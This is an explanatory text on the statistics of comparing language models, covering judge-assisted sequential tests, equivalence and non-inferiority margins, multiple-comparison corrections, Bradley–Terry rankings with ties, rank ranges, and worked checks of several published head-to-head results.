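Zhou and colleagues combine a betting-based statistical test with an automatic judge to decide whether a model update improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than a stated tolerance. The judge assesses every prompt, and people label prompts one at a time until the evidence is conclusive. In simulations with a tolerance of 5 points, reaching a decision on an update that truly raised accuracy by 7 points could take 1,535 human labels with an 84% accurate judge and 518 with a 99.9% accurate one.

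Their method also chooses which prompts to label. Choosing them at random instead, with the same judge and the same bets, took only 1.16 times as many labels on average in the simulations and 1.36 times as many on a set of multiple-choice questions. This fits Lee's finding that clever allocation has limited value, although Lee's evaluator did not have the advance information about individual prompts that a good judge provides.

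### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A's p-value of 0.36 does not show that A and B are equal, because a comparison with 30 decisive tasks would miss the difference 82% of the time even if A's true decisive win rate were 60%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies what happens when evaluators replace one judge model with another, reports the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated as 2.8 standard errors. For A's record, that effect is a net margin of 38 points.

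Claims of equality are common for compressed models, which are smaller versions of a model that cost less to run. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none specified in advance how large a difference would count as equal. Singh also ran two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but the first version got 9.1% of the problems right that the second got wrong, and the second got 8.5% right that the first got wrong. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ on many individual questions. Among 1,707 comparisons from public records, 145 had identical accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models still got different questions right.

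### An equivalence test on A's record

To show that two models are about equal, the evaluator first states the largest difference that would not matter, called the equivalence margin. Suppose that a net margin within 10 points either way would make no difference to a company. The evaluator then carries out two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST, and has to reject both of these hypotheses:

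- A's net margin is −10 points or lower.
- A's net margin is +10 points or higher.

A's net margin is 15 points, with a standard error of 13.5. This is 1.85 standard errors above −10, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the true margin is −10 or lower (p = 0.03). But the observed margin is also above +10, so the evaluator cannot reject the hypothesis that the true margin is +10 or higher (p = 0.64). The test therefore does not show that A and B are equivalent.

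A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. The models can be called equal only if the interval lies entirely between −10 and +10, and A's interval extends from −7 to +37, so they cannot. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error at its end of the interval.

No record of 40 tasks with 10 ties could have passed the equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Even if A and B had each won 15, the 90% interval for the difference would extend 22.5 points either side of zero. If the models are truly equal and tie on a quarter of tasks, about 640 tasks are needed for an 80% chance of passing. If A is truly 5 points ahead, which is still within the margin, the same chance requires about 1,850.

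Singh gives a formula for such calculations, in which the share of decisive tasks plays the same role as here:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (1 − t)/margin²

For the two compressed models, 17.7% of the results differed, and a margin of 2 points gives a requirement of 2,730 problems. If the models are truly equal, this gives about 60% power, not the 80% Singh states, because each one-sided test would pass 80% of the time and both must pass. Reaching 80% power means replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems.

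Whether two models count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five versions of a language model in ten pairs. At a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, five pairs were equivalent, and at 0.03 all ten were. The margin also needs to be justified. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) set a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale, noting that a common rule of thumb would have allowed 0.44. The 90% interval for the difference between its model and GPT-4o mini ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the two counted as equivalent, but they would not have with a margin of 0.2.

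That interval also excludes zero, so a difference can be statistically detectable and still small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) found such differences between language models' scores on English and Korean puzzles. A paired test detected a gap for 4 of 12 models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the stated margin of 10.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because any record is "equivalent" within a wide enough margin. A's interval, for example, fits inside ±38 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses margins set after the fact only to state which differences the data exclude, and calls a result inconclusive when the data exclude only differences too large to be useful.

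Adding easy tasks can also make two models look equivalent. If the evaluator adds 200 tasks on which A and B are certain to tie, the record becomes 18–210–12 and the 90% interval for the net margin narrows to between −1 and +6 points. The models now pass as equivalent within 10 points, although A still wins 60% of decisive tasks. An equivalence claim based on the net margin is therefore meaningful only if the tasks are a fair sample of the work that users will do.

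### A non-inferiority test on A's record

Evaluators often need to rule out a difference in only one direction. If A is much cheaper than B, a company may only need to know that A is not much worse. A non-inferiority test keeps only the lower limit. With the same 10-point margin, the company would accept A if it loses at most 10 more tasks than it wins in every 100.

A passed this half of the equivalence test. Its 90% interval starts at −7 points, above −10, so A is non-inferior to B at the one-sided 5% level. The Bonett and Price interval, which is better suited to small records, starts at −7.6 and leads to the same conclusion. Clinical trials often use a stricter 2.5% level, which corresponds to the 95% interval. That interval starts at −11.4 points, so A would fail. The evaluator should choose both the level and the margin before collecting verdicts.

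The same record does not show that B is non-inferior to A. B's net margin is −15 points, and the interval extends down to −37. A company that uses B could justify trying the cheaper A, but a company that uses A has no comparable evidence for switching to B.

A's pass on the non-inferiority test was lucky. If the models were truly equal, a 40-task comparison with this tie rate would show non-inferiority within a 10-point margin only about 18% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 460 tasks.

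Chess programmers also use the SPRT to test for non-inferiority, for example to check that deleting some code doesn't weaken the program. They set one hypothesis for the difference in strength slightly below zero and the other slightly above. In February 2026 a simplification of Stockfish passed such a test after 517,472 games, although it lost 304 more games than it won, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026). The test showed that any loss of strength was very small.

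If a company replaces its model several times a year and each time accepts one that may be a few points worse than the last, it could end up with a much worse model even though every replacement passed its test. Comparing each candidate with the original model as well as the current one would reveal the decline.

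## Ranking several models from head-to-head records

Comparing every pair of models produces one record for two models, 15 for six and 45 for ten. Each additional pair is another chance that one model will come out ahead by luck, and the records may not be consistent with a single ranking.

### False winners among 15 pairs

Suppose six models are equally good and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level. If the 15 tests were independent, which would require separate tasks and outputs for every pair, the chance of at least one false winner would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. When all six models do the same tasks, one model's lucky outputs affect five of the tests, so false winners tend to come in groups and the chance of having any is lower. For tests that compare average scores, it is about 37%. The expected number of false winners is 0.75 in both cases.

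Holm's correction, which Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps the chance of any false winner at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the 15 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that pair and all remaining pairs as undecided. The table shows this procedure for the five most lopsided of the 15 records, which are invented and have 30 decisive tasks each.

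| Record | Sign-test p | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–5 | 0.0003 | 0.0033 | Winner |
| 24–6 | 0.0014 | 0.0036 | Winner |
| 23–7 | 0.0052 | 0.0038 | Undecided, stop here |
| 22–8 | 0.016 | – | Undecided |
| 21–9 | 0.043 | – | Undecided |

All five would count as significant if tested alone. With the correction, the first pair to pass needs a score of at least 24–6, because the p-value for 23–7 is above the threshold of 0.0033. A score of 23–7 is enough only after six other pairs have passed, which raises the threshold to 0.05/9.

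Holm's correction keeps the chance of declaring any false winner at or below 5%. Suppose m of the 15 pairs are truly equal. Before the first false winner, the procedure can have found at most 15 − m real ones, so the threshold it then applies is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m equal pairs has a p-value that small is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. This holds however the tests depend on each other, which is partly why Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) choose Holm's method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*.

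The Holm correction reduces power. With 30 decisive tasks, the chance of detecting a true 70% win rate falls from 59% to 16%. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power at the first Holm threshold takes about 357 decisive tasks, compared with 196 for a single test. A large enough lead still passes the first threshold. Vrdoljak and colleagues' seven models form 21 pairs, so that threshold is 0.0024, and Qwen 3.8 Max's 64–4–32 record against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a p-value below 0.002.

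An evaluator can recover some power by testing fewer pairs. If the evaluator only needs to compare a new model with each of five others, there are five tests, the first threshold is 0.01, and a 23–7 record meets it. The evaluator has to choose those pairs before seeing any results, because testing only the most lopsided of 15 records would again inflate the false-positive rate.

### The luck of the best of many

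Choosing the top model also inflates its score. Suppose ten models are each exactly as good as a baseline, and each faces it on 30 decisive tasks. Each win rate has a standard error of 9.1 points, and the highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value of 50%, so the best of the ten scores about 64% by luck alone. With five models the figure is about 61%, and with 20 it is about 67%. The chance that at least one of the ten wins 21 or more tasks, which would look like a significant win over the baseline, is 19%.

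These figures assume that the ten records are independent. If all ten models face the same baseline outputs, a poor baseline output helps all of them, so their records are positively correlated. With equal models and no ties, the correlation between two models' verdicts on a task is one third, which lowers the top-scoring model's average score to about 61.5%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, where a handful of companies could test several private variants of a model and withdraw scores they did not like. Choosing the best score biased the published results. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has marked the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the public release. In a small comparison, the evaluator can likewise run the best model again on new tasks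 and report only the new result, which will average 50% if the model is no better than the baseline.

### One score per model

The Bradley–Terry model turns a set of pairwise records into one score per model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

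The predicted win rate depends only on the ratio of the two models' strengths. If A beats B 60% of the time, its strength is 1.5 times B's. If B also beats a third model, C, 60% of the time, A's strength is 2.25 times C's, so A should beat C 69% of the time. Elo ratings express the same ratios on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

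The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed records most probable. With these strengths, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Suppose A beats B 18–12, B beats C 18–12, and A and C finish 15–15. The totals are 33 wins for A, 30 for B and 27 for C, out of 60 games each. The fitted probabilities are 53.3% for A against B, 53.3% for B against C and 56.7% for A against C. A's fitted probability against B is lower than its 60% record because A won only half its games against C, which lost to B.

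An analyst can add terms for known biases to the statistical model. Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. These votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May, Arena added a term for each bias, so the biases no longer affect the scores.

### Ties in the Bradley–Terry model

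The basic model has no ties. The usual fix, which Chatbot Arena's developers adopted, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own, controlled by a parameter ν. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that the judge calls a tie when the difference between two performances falls below a threshold:

P(i wins) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ)

P(j wins) = πⱼ/(νπᵢ + πⱼ)

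P(tie) = 1 − P(i wins) − P(j wins)

Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(i wins) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

For A's record of 18–10–12 against B, the choice changes the size of the lead.

| Treatment of ties | Fitted ν | A's strength divided by B's | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
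| Half a win each | – | 1.35 | 53 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.69 | 1.38 | 56 |
| Davidson | 0.68 | 1.50 | 70 |
| Dropped | – | 1.50 | 70 |

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both reproduce the 45%, 25% and 30% exactly, so one record cannot show which is right. Ratings from systems that treat ties differently are not comparable, even if both are called Elo.

Both extensions assume that evenly matched models tie more often, and both use a single ν for every pair. Ameli and colleagues, in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found a single ν too rigid for about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They gave each pair its own tie parameter, the sum of a contribution from each model. They described these contributions with a limited number of factors to reduce the number of parameters.

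They report that this factored tie model reduced errors by two orders of magnitude. That figure fits their check on each chatbot's overall win, loss and tie rates, which is an easy test because errors on individual pairs cancel out. For the number of ties in each pair, the Rao–Kupper model's typical error fell about sixfold with 20 factors, from 103.5 to 16.8. On the tenth of the data held back from fitting, the error fell from 67.4 to 32.1 with ten factors but was 66.4 with 20. The 20-factor model has 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs, so it was partly fitting noise. The top chatbots' ranks were stable across all versions of the model.

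Those pairs had about 400 votes each on average. An evaluator with 40 tasks per pair should count ties as half wins or drop them. Neither choice makes a comparison with very frequent ties reliable. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) found in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* that Bradley–Terry scores with ties as half wins needed many more comparisons to stabilize when ties were common. When they simulated three models that guessed at random on 1,000 yes/no items, all three had 50% accuracy, but the Bradley–Terry ranking still put one ahead.

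### Cycles

A single score per model implies a consistent order. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. Real records can break this rule. Suppose a third of the tasks are spreadsheets, a third are letters and a third are code, and the models always finish in these orders:

| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | A | B | C |
| Letters | B | C | A |
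| Code | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on two thirds of the tasks, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. The judge ranks the models consistently on each task, but no overall ranking agrees with all three results. Bradley–Terry gives the models equal scores and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the actual rate is two thirds.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains the problem by counting parameters. Comparing n AI models gives n(n − 1)/2 win rates, which the Bradley–Terry model describes with n − 1 numbers. For six AI models, it uses five numbers to describe 15 win rates. Singh and Davidov (2026) write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that analysts rarely check the assumption although violations are common, and they propose tests that look for cycles.

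A small comparison can also produce a cycle by chance. If three models are equally good and their three records are independent, the winners form a cycle a quarter of the time, ignoring tied records. If each model in the cycle beats the next 18–12, each record has a p-value of 0.36, so the cycle is no evidence that the models have different specialities.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, treat cycles as a fault in the data. They reword each prompt several ways, collect a language model's verdicts on every version, and discard the versions that produce too many cycles before fitting the scores. This makes sense if the cycles come from an erratic judge, but if they come from real differences in what the models are good at, it makes the models look more consistently ordered than they are. A table of all the pairwise records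 would then be more informative. An evaluator who needs one number per model without assuming a consistent order can average each model's win rate over all its opponents, provided that every pair has met.

### How much the scores add to small records

With two models, Bradley–Terry only restates the record and its uncertainty in different units. A's 18–12 record becomes a lead of 70 Elo points, with a 95% margin of about 127 either way. For comparison, an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind Arena's leaderboard, gives its top model a margin of about 6.5 points from about 140,000 votes.

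With three or more models, the fit can also use indirect evidence, since A's and B's results against C help estimate the gap between A and B. If six evenly matched models met in every pairing on 30 decisive tasks, and each pairing had its own tasks, the fitted gap between two models would be as precise as one from 90 direct tasks. Most small evaluations reuse the same tasks for every pair, which makes the gain much smaller. If the judge's verdicts on each task rank the six outputs in a single order, the fitted gap is only as precise as one from about 39 direct tasks, and adding more models can never raise that number above 45. These gains also depend on the models having a consistent order.

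*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses 81,150 Arena votes on 30 models across ten kinds of task, or about 19 votes per pair of models on each kind. It reports that a separate Bradley–Terry fit for each kind of task had too few votes to determine the ranks precisely. Its own method does better by sharing information between the kinds of task, which works only if the models' results follow a common pattern.

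### Rank ranges from confidence intervals

A list from first to last hides all this uncertainty. Arena therefore publishes a rank range, which it calls a "rank spread", next to each model's position. LMArena, as the company was then called, set out the rule. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends are higher than its lower end. Three invented models show how it works:

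| Model | Score | 95% interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1060 | 1040 to 1080 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 1030 | 1010 to 1050 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1000 | 980 to 1020 | 2 | 3 |

Q could be first because the lower end of P's interval, 1040, is below the upper end of Q's, 1050. Q could also be third because the upper end of R's interval, 1020, is above the lower end of Q's, 1010. The site previously published only the best rank, which favored new models with few votes and therefore wide intervals.

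A test of P against Q alone would put P ahead, although their intervals overlap. Each score has a standard error of 10.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 14.4. The 30-point gap is 2.08 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.038. Checking whether the intervals overlap is not a substitute for this test, because it in effect uses a standard error of 20.4 for the gap.

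Conversely, if two systems' 95% intervals do not overlap, a paired test at the 5% level should also find a significant difference. The gap between the systems is then more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors, and the standard error of a difference can never exceed that sum. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks systems on 4,861 test items, nevertheless reports that a paired test found no significant difference between some systems with separate intervals. That test was presumably stricter in some way.

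The overlap check is too strict for one pair, which partly offsets the lack of any correction in Arena's rule for the number of pairs. Under Holm's correction, the gap between P and R is clearly significant, but the other two pairs each have a p-value of 0.038, above the second threshold of 0.025, so neither is significant. A model's best rank is then one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. The ranges for P, Q and R are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, the same as under Arena's rule. When Neuhof and Benjamini compared the two methods on 45 Arena models, the ranges were identical for about half of them, and Holm's were wider for nearly all the rest.

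In their simulations, when some models were exactly equal, bootstrap rank ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the Holm ranges. The ranges in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* come from a bootstrap, so they may be too narrow where systems are nearly tied.

A rank range also depends on the choice of sampling unit. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, the rank ranges clearly separated the models. When they counted the 57 subjects instead, to allow for new subjects, the ranges overlapped and three models could each have been fourth.

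### Ranges that hold for all models at once

A 95% rank range for a model chosen beforehand can miss that model's true rank 5% of the time. If a reader looks at all six ranges, or at whichever model came first, the evaluator needs a method whose ranges all contain the true ranks in 95% of evaluations.

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, built such ranges from a few human verdicts and many from a language model, using the correction for judge error described earlier. They estimate each model's average win rate against the others and draw one ellipsoid that contains all the true win rates together with 95% probability in large samples. They rank one model above another only if no point in the ellipsoid gives the two equal win rates. The method doesn't assume a consistent order among the pairs, but covering all the win rates with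 one ellipsoid makes it harder to separate two models. With six models, the estimated win rates of two models must differ by at least 3.55 standard errors. Testing each pair separately, with the 5% error rate divided equally among the 15 pairs, would require 2.94.

Newer methods work directly on the gaps between models, because the gaps determine the ranks. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, simulate how large the biggest error among all the gaps is likely to be, and make every interval wide enough to cover it. For six models with equal, independent errors, the requirement falls to 2.85 standard errors. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same approach and explains that if every interval contains the true gap, every order and rank range the method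 reports is correct.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also let each model's score depend on the prompt. With about 55,000 votes that included five older models, they calculated ranges for different prompt lengths, measured in tokens:

| Prompt length | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 88 tokens | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 240 to 351 tokens | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
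| Over 1,127 tokens | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

For long prompts, the votes were consistent with every possible order of the models. Another analysis ranked ten newer models on ten categories of prompt. Grok 4 was clearly first on prompts that ask for something specific, but its possible ranks on problem solving ran from 6 to 10. Each of the 100 ranges is valid only on its own, so as many as five could be wrong.

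### When to report a shared rank

Models should share a rank when the data do not establish their order. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, for example, describes the systems at the top of its leaderboard as a band instead of numbering them. A shared rank means only that the evaluation could not distinguish the models, because showing that they are equal requires an equivalence test.

Models do not always separate into distinct bands. In the example above, Q overlaps with both P and R, but P is clearly ahead of R. Ranking all three joint first would hide P's lead over R, while ranking them 1, 2 and 3 would imply unsupported differences between P and Q and between Q and R. Giving P the range 1–2, Q 1–3 and R 2–3 avoids both mistakes.

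For six models with 30 decisive tasks per pair, the rank ranges will often be close to 1–6, because a pair separates only when one model wins at least 24 of the 30 tasks. In that case, the evaluator should publish the 15 records and say that the comparison did not establish an order. Someone who still has to pick a model can decide on price or speed, as Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest for prompts where the ranking is uninformative. If the choice was always between two particular models, the evaluator needs only a sign test on that pair, not a ranking.

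## Checking a published head-to-head result

Published comparisons often leave out the number of ties, the number of tasks behind the judgments, or the other setups the evaluator tried. A reader can often work out the missing figures, or narrow them down enough to see whether the claim could be true.

### The check in seven steps

1. Recover the counts. Multiply each percentage by the number of tasks and look for a whole number. With fewer than 1,000 tasks, a percentage given to one decimal place fits at most one count. If no count fits, the evaluator probably averaged over something else, such as individual answers. Some percentages have no counts behind them at all. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.2 on a set of 220 tasks, and translated this into a win rate of about 70%. That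 is a prediction from ratings, so it does not mean that Opus won 154 of the 220.

2. Find the tie rule. *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, gives a tie with a human expert the full dollar value of the work (*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) follows GDPval here). *Screen2Bench* (2026), which turns screen recordings into tests of computer use, calls some comparisons a tie if the scores differ by no more than 5% of the larger one. The rule can also be unclear. *GAMEGO* (2026), on training AI agents to build games, gives the denominator of its percentages as wins plus losses in one place and wins plus ties in another, which may be a slip. Model A's record would score 60% by the first and 64% by the second.

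3. Count tasks, not judgments. *Screen2Bench* reports 72 comparisons per model, but they come from only three applications, with four pairs of builds for each and six measures for each pair. It warns that these are not 72 independent runs. The wins and losses in *GAMEGO* are reviewers' judgments, not distinct tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists five runs on each of 40 science problems and three on each of 66 command-line tasks. Both tests produce about 200 results per model, but the second covers 65% more tasks.

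4. Put an interval on the net margin. The Bonett and Price interval needs only W, L and n. If there are several verdicts per task, average them within each task first.

5. Run a paired test. W and L are enough for the sign test, but a test on graded scores needs the results for each task. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgment of AI agents, compared each model with the next one in its ranking on the same 38 tasks and resampled the tasks to get intervals. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1.9 times better than GPT-6 Astra, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.8. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 against Claude Opus 5.5 the verdict was "no detectable change", with an interval that allows Sonnet to be 1.4 times better or about 1.3 times worse.

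6. Ask what else the evaluator tried, and whether they fixed the number of tasks in advance. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, tested a way of writing prompts from a few examples of what people prefer. They compared ten versions with a standard training method, on 100 instructions per dataset, and adopted the version with the highest average win rate, 69.8%. That average covers five datasets, and over all seven it was 65.0%. The results also changed a lot with the number of examples. On one dataset the win rate was 93% with 20 examples and 27% with 30. The standard error with 100 instructions is at most 5 points, so the choice of instructions can't explain this. The method probably depends heavily on which examples it happens to draw, and a score from one draw is then a poor guide to the next.

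7. State the strongest claim the data allow. If the interval for the net margin excludes zero after a correction for the other comparisons, the evaluator can say that A is better on tasks of this kind. If the interval includes zero but stays above a limit set beforehand, the evaluator can say that A is not much worse than B. Otherwise the claim is only that A won more often on these tasks.

### When only a win rate and a task count are available

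Suppose a company announces that its model "won 60%" of 40 comparisons with a rival and does not mention ties. The 60% could be any of the four rates that treat ties differently, and each rate is consistent with several combinations of wins, ties and losses.

| If the 60% is the | Possible records (W–T–L) | Net margin (points) | Exact sign-test p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 24–0–16 to 24–16–0 | +20 to +60 | 0.27 to under 0.001 |
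| Decisive win rate | 24–0–16 to 3–35–2 | +2.5 to +20 | 0.27 to 1 |
| Half-credit win rate | 24–0–16 to 8–32–0 | +20 | 0.27 to 0.008 |
| Win-or-tie rate | 24–0–16 to 0–24–16 | −40 to +20 | 0.27 at best for the company's model |

The announcement is consistent with 24 wins, no ties and 16 losses, however the company counted ties, so it does not show that the model is better. If the company dropped ties or counted them as successes, no record consistent with the announcement would make the lead statistically significant. If it counted them as successes, the rival could even have won every task that did not end in a tie.

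A raw or half-credit rate is more useful with more tasks, because significance is hardest to reach when there are no ties. At 60%, either rate is significant from about 110 independent tasks upwards, however many were ties. A reader who knows the figure is a half-credit rate can also calculate the interval as if there were no ties, which gives −11 to +49 points here. Any ties would make the true interval narrower.

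Similar reasoning works when a report gives two models' pass rates on the same tasks but not which tasks each one passed. A reader can try every possible overlap between the tasks the two models passed and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Acceptance rates of 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4%

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) compared three AI research agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 42 management-consulting prompts. A former consultant scored each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria. A response was acceptable if it averaged at least 2.5, had no zeros, and passed at least 80% of a list of factual checks. Claude and o3 each met this standard on 9.5% of prompts, and Gemini on 21.4%.

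The rates for Claude and o3 each represent 4 of 42 responses, and Gemini's represents 9 of 42. One response changes a rate by 2.4 percentage points. The 95% Wilson intervals are 4% to 22% for Claude and o3, and 12% to 36% for Gemini.

The acceptance rates set a minimum p-value for McNemar's test, even though they don't show which prompts each agent passed. If Gemini passed all four prompts that Claude passed, the split is 5–0, which has an exact p-value of 0.0625, and any smaller overlap gives a higher one. Asthana and colleagues also report that only three prompts were passed by two agents, and none by all three, so the overlap between Gemini and Claude is at most three.

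| Prompts both passed | Only Gemini | Only Claude | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The same table applies to Gemini and o3, and Claude and o3 are level. No pair differs significantly, whichever prompts the agents passed.

The small counts also weaken two other claims in the paper. It attributes the three-point gap between its lowest acceptance rate and the higher minimum in a similar benchmark, APEX-Agents, to stricter grading and deliberate traps in the prompts, but three points is about one response. It also calls Gemini the clear leader because Gemini had the best combined score on 19 prompts, against 13 for Claude and 10 for o3. However, o3 had the highest average combined score, and if each agent were equally likely to be best on any prompt, a split at least this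 uneven would happen about 22% of the time.

Asthana and colleagues caution that effect sizes in their smallest group, which has six prompts, "describe magnitude but not inferential precision". The same caution applies to the acceptance rates.

The paper does contain one difference that is probably real. At least one criterion got a zero in 14 of Claude's responses but only 2 of o3's. The split is somewhere between 14–2 and 12–0, so the p-value is at most 0.004. That is significant after correcting for the three pairs of agents, but it may not be after correcting for all 21 comparisons in the main results table, where Holm's first threshold is 0.0024. The data therefore support saying that all three agents fell short on most of the prompts and that o3 probably had fewer outright failures than Claude, but not ranking the agents by acceptance rate.

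### A win rate of 39.1% among four answers

In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) propose COALA, a way to train a language model on human preferences that needs little computing power. They compared it with ORPO, the widely used DPO, and SFT, which is ordinary training on example answers. For each of 25 educational questions, 107 volunteers from a deep learning class and the technology industry picked the most helpful of four answers, one from each method.

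COALA got 39.1% of the choices, DPO 28.8%, SFT 16.6% and ORPO 15.5%. An even split among four options would be 25% each, so 39.1% is a good score. Feng and Pilanci give it a Wald interval of ±9.2 points and describe COALA's win rates as "statistically distinct from the baselines". They argue that the lower end of COALA's interval, 29.9%, is above the upper ends for SFT and ORPO. They leave out DPO, whose interval reaches 37.4% and so overlaps with COALA's.

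Using the Wald formula makes little difference here, since the Wilson interval is 30.4% to 48.6%. The larger problem is comparing separate intervals. The net margin formula applies directly to the gap between COALA and DPO, counting a choice of COALA as a win, a choice of DPO as a loss and any other choice as a tie. The table uses Feng and Pilanci's sample size of 107.

| COALA against | Margin (points) | 95% interval (points) | Large-sample p |
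|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.3 | −5.2 to +25.8 | 0.20 |
| SFT | 22.5 | +9.0 to +36.0 | 0.002 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | +10.3 to +36.9 | 0.001 |

The claim therefore holds for SFT and ORPO but not for DPO, the strongest rival. On a second set of questions, about film reviews, COALA led DPO by 42.7% to 24.8%, and the same calculation gives a p-value of 0.02.

The sample size is also doubtful. The 39.1% can't be a share of 107 people, because 41 people would be 38.3% and 42 would be 39.3%. It must be an average over the 25 questions, which makes 2,675 choices. A formula that treats each person as making one choice probably gives too wide an interval for a claim about how other people would answer these same questions. For a claim about new questions, the sample size is 25.

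Feng and Pilanci publish results for seven of the 25 educational questions. COALA led DPO by an average of 31 points on those seven, so its lead on the other 18 averaged only about 2 points. If the lead varied as much among the 18 as among the seven, an interval based on all 25 questions would run from about 0 to 20 points. Results for every question would make that assumption unnecessary.

A share of four-way choices also does not give a head-to-head win rate. About 32% of choices went to SFT or ORPO. If those had all gone to DPO instead, COALA would lose to DPO 39% to 61%, and if they had all gone to COALA, it would win 71% to 29%. On AlpacaEval2, a test with an automated judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the educational data scored 40.9% with COALA and 40.7% with DPO. The survey supports the claim that these volunteers preferred COALA's answers to those of SFT and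 ORPO, but whether COALA beats DPO on educational questions is still open.

### A record of 53 wins, 6 ties and 41 losses

The software test by Vrdoljak and colleagues is much easier to check because they publish the counts. Claude Opus 5.5 won 53 comparisons against GPT-6 Astra, tied 6 and lost 41, a net margin of 12 points with a Bonett and Price interval of −6.9 to +30.5. The sign test gives an exact p-value of 0.26 and a mid-p value of 0.22. This is consistent with their own analysis of the average scores, which gives an interval of −1.4 to +9.7 points for Opus's lead.

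Each model's score on a task is its average over five runs, and only an exact match counts as a tie, so even the smallest difference counts as a win. Based on how much the two models' scores varied between runs, chance alone would typically move the gap on a task by about 7 points. Some of the 94 decisive tasks could therefore have a different winner in a rerun.

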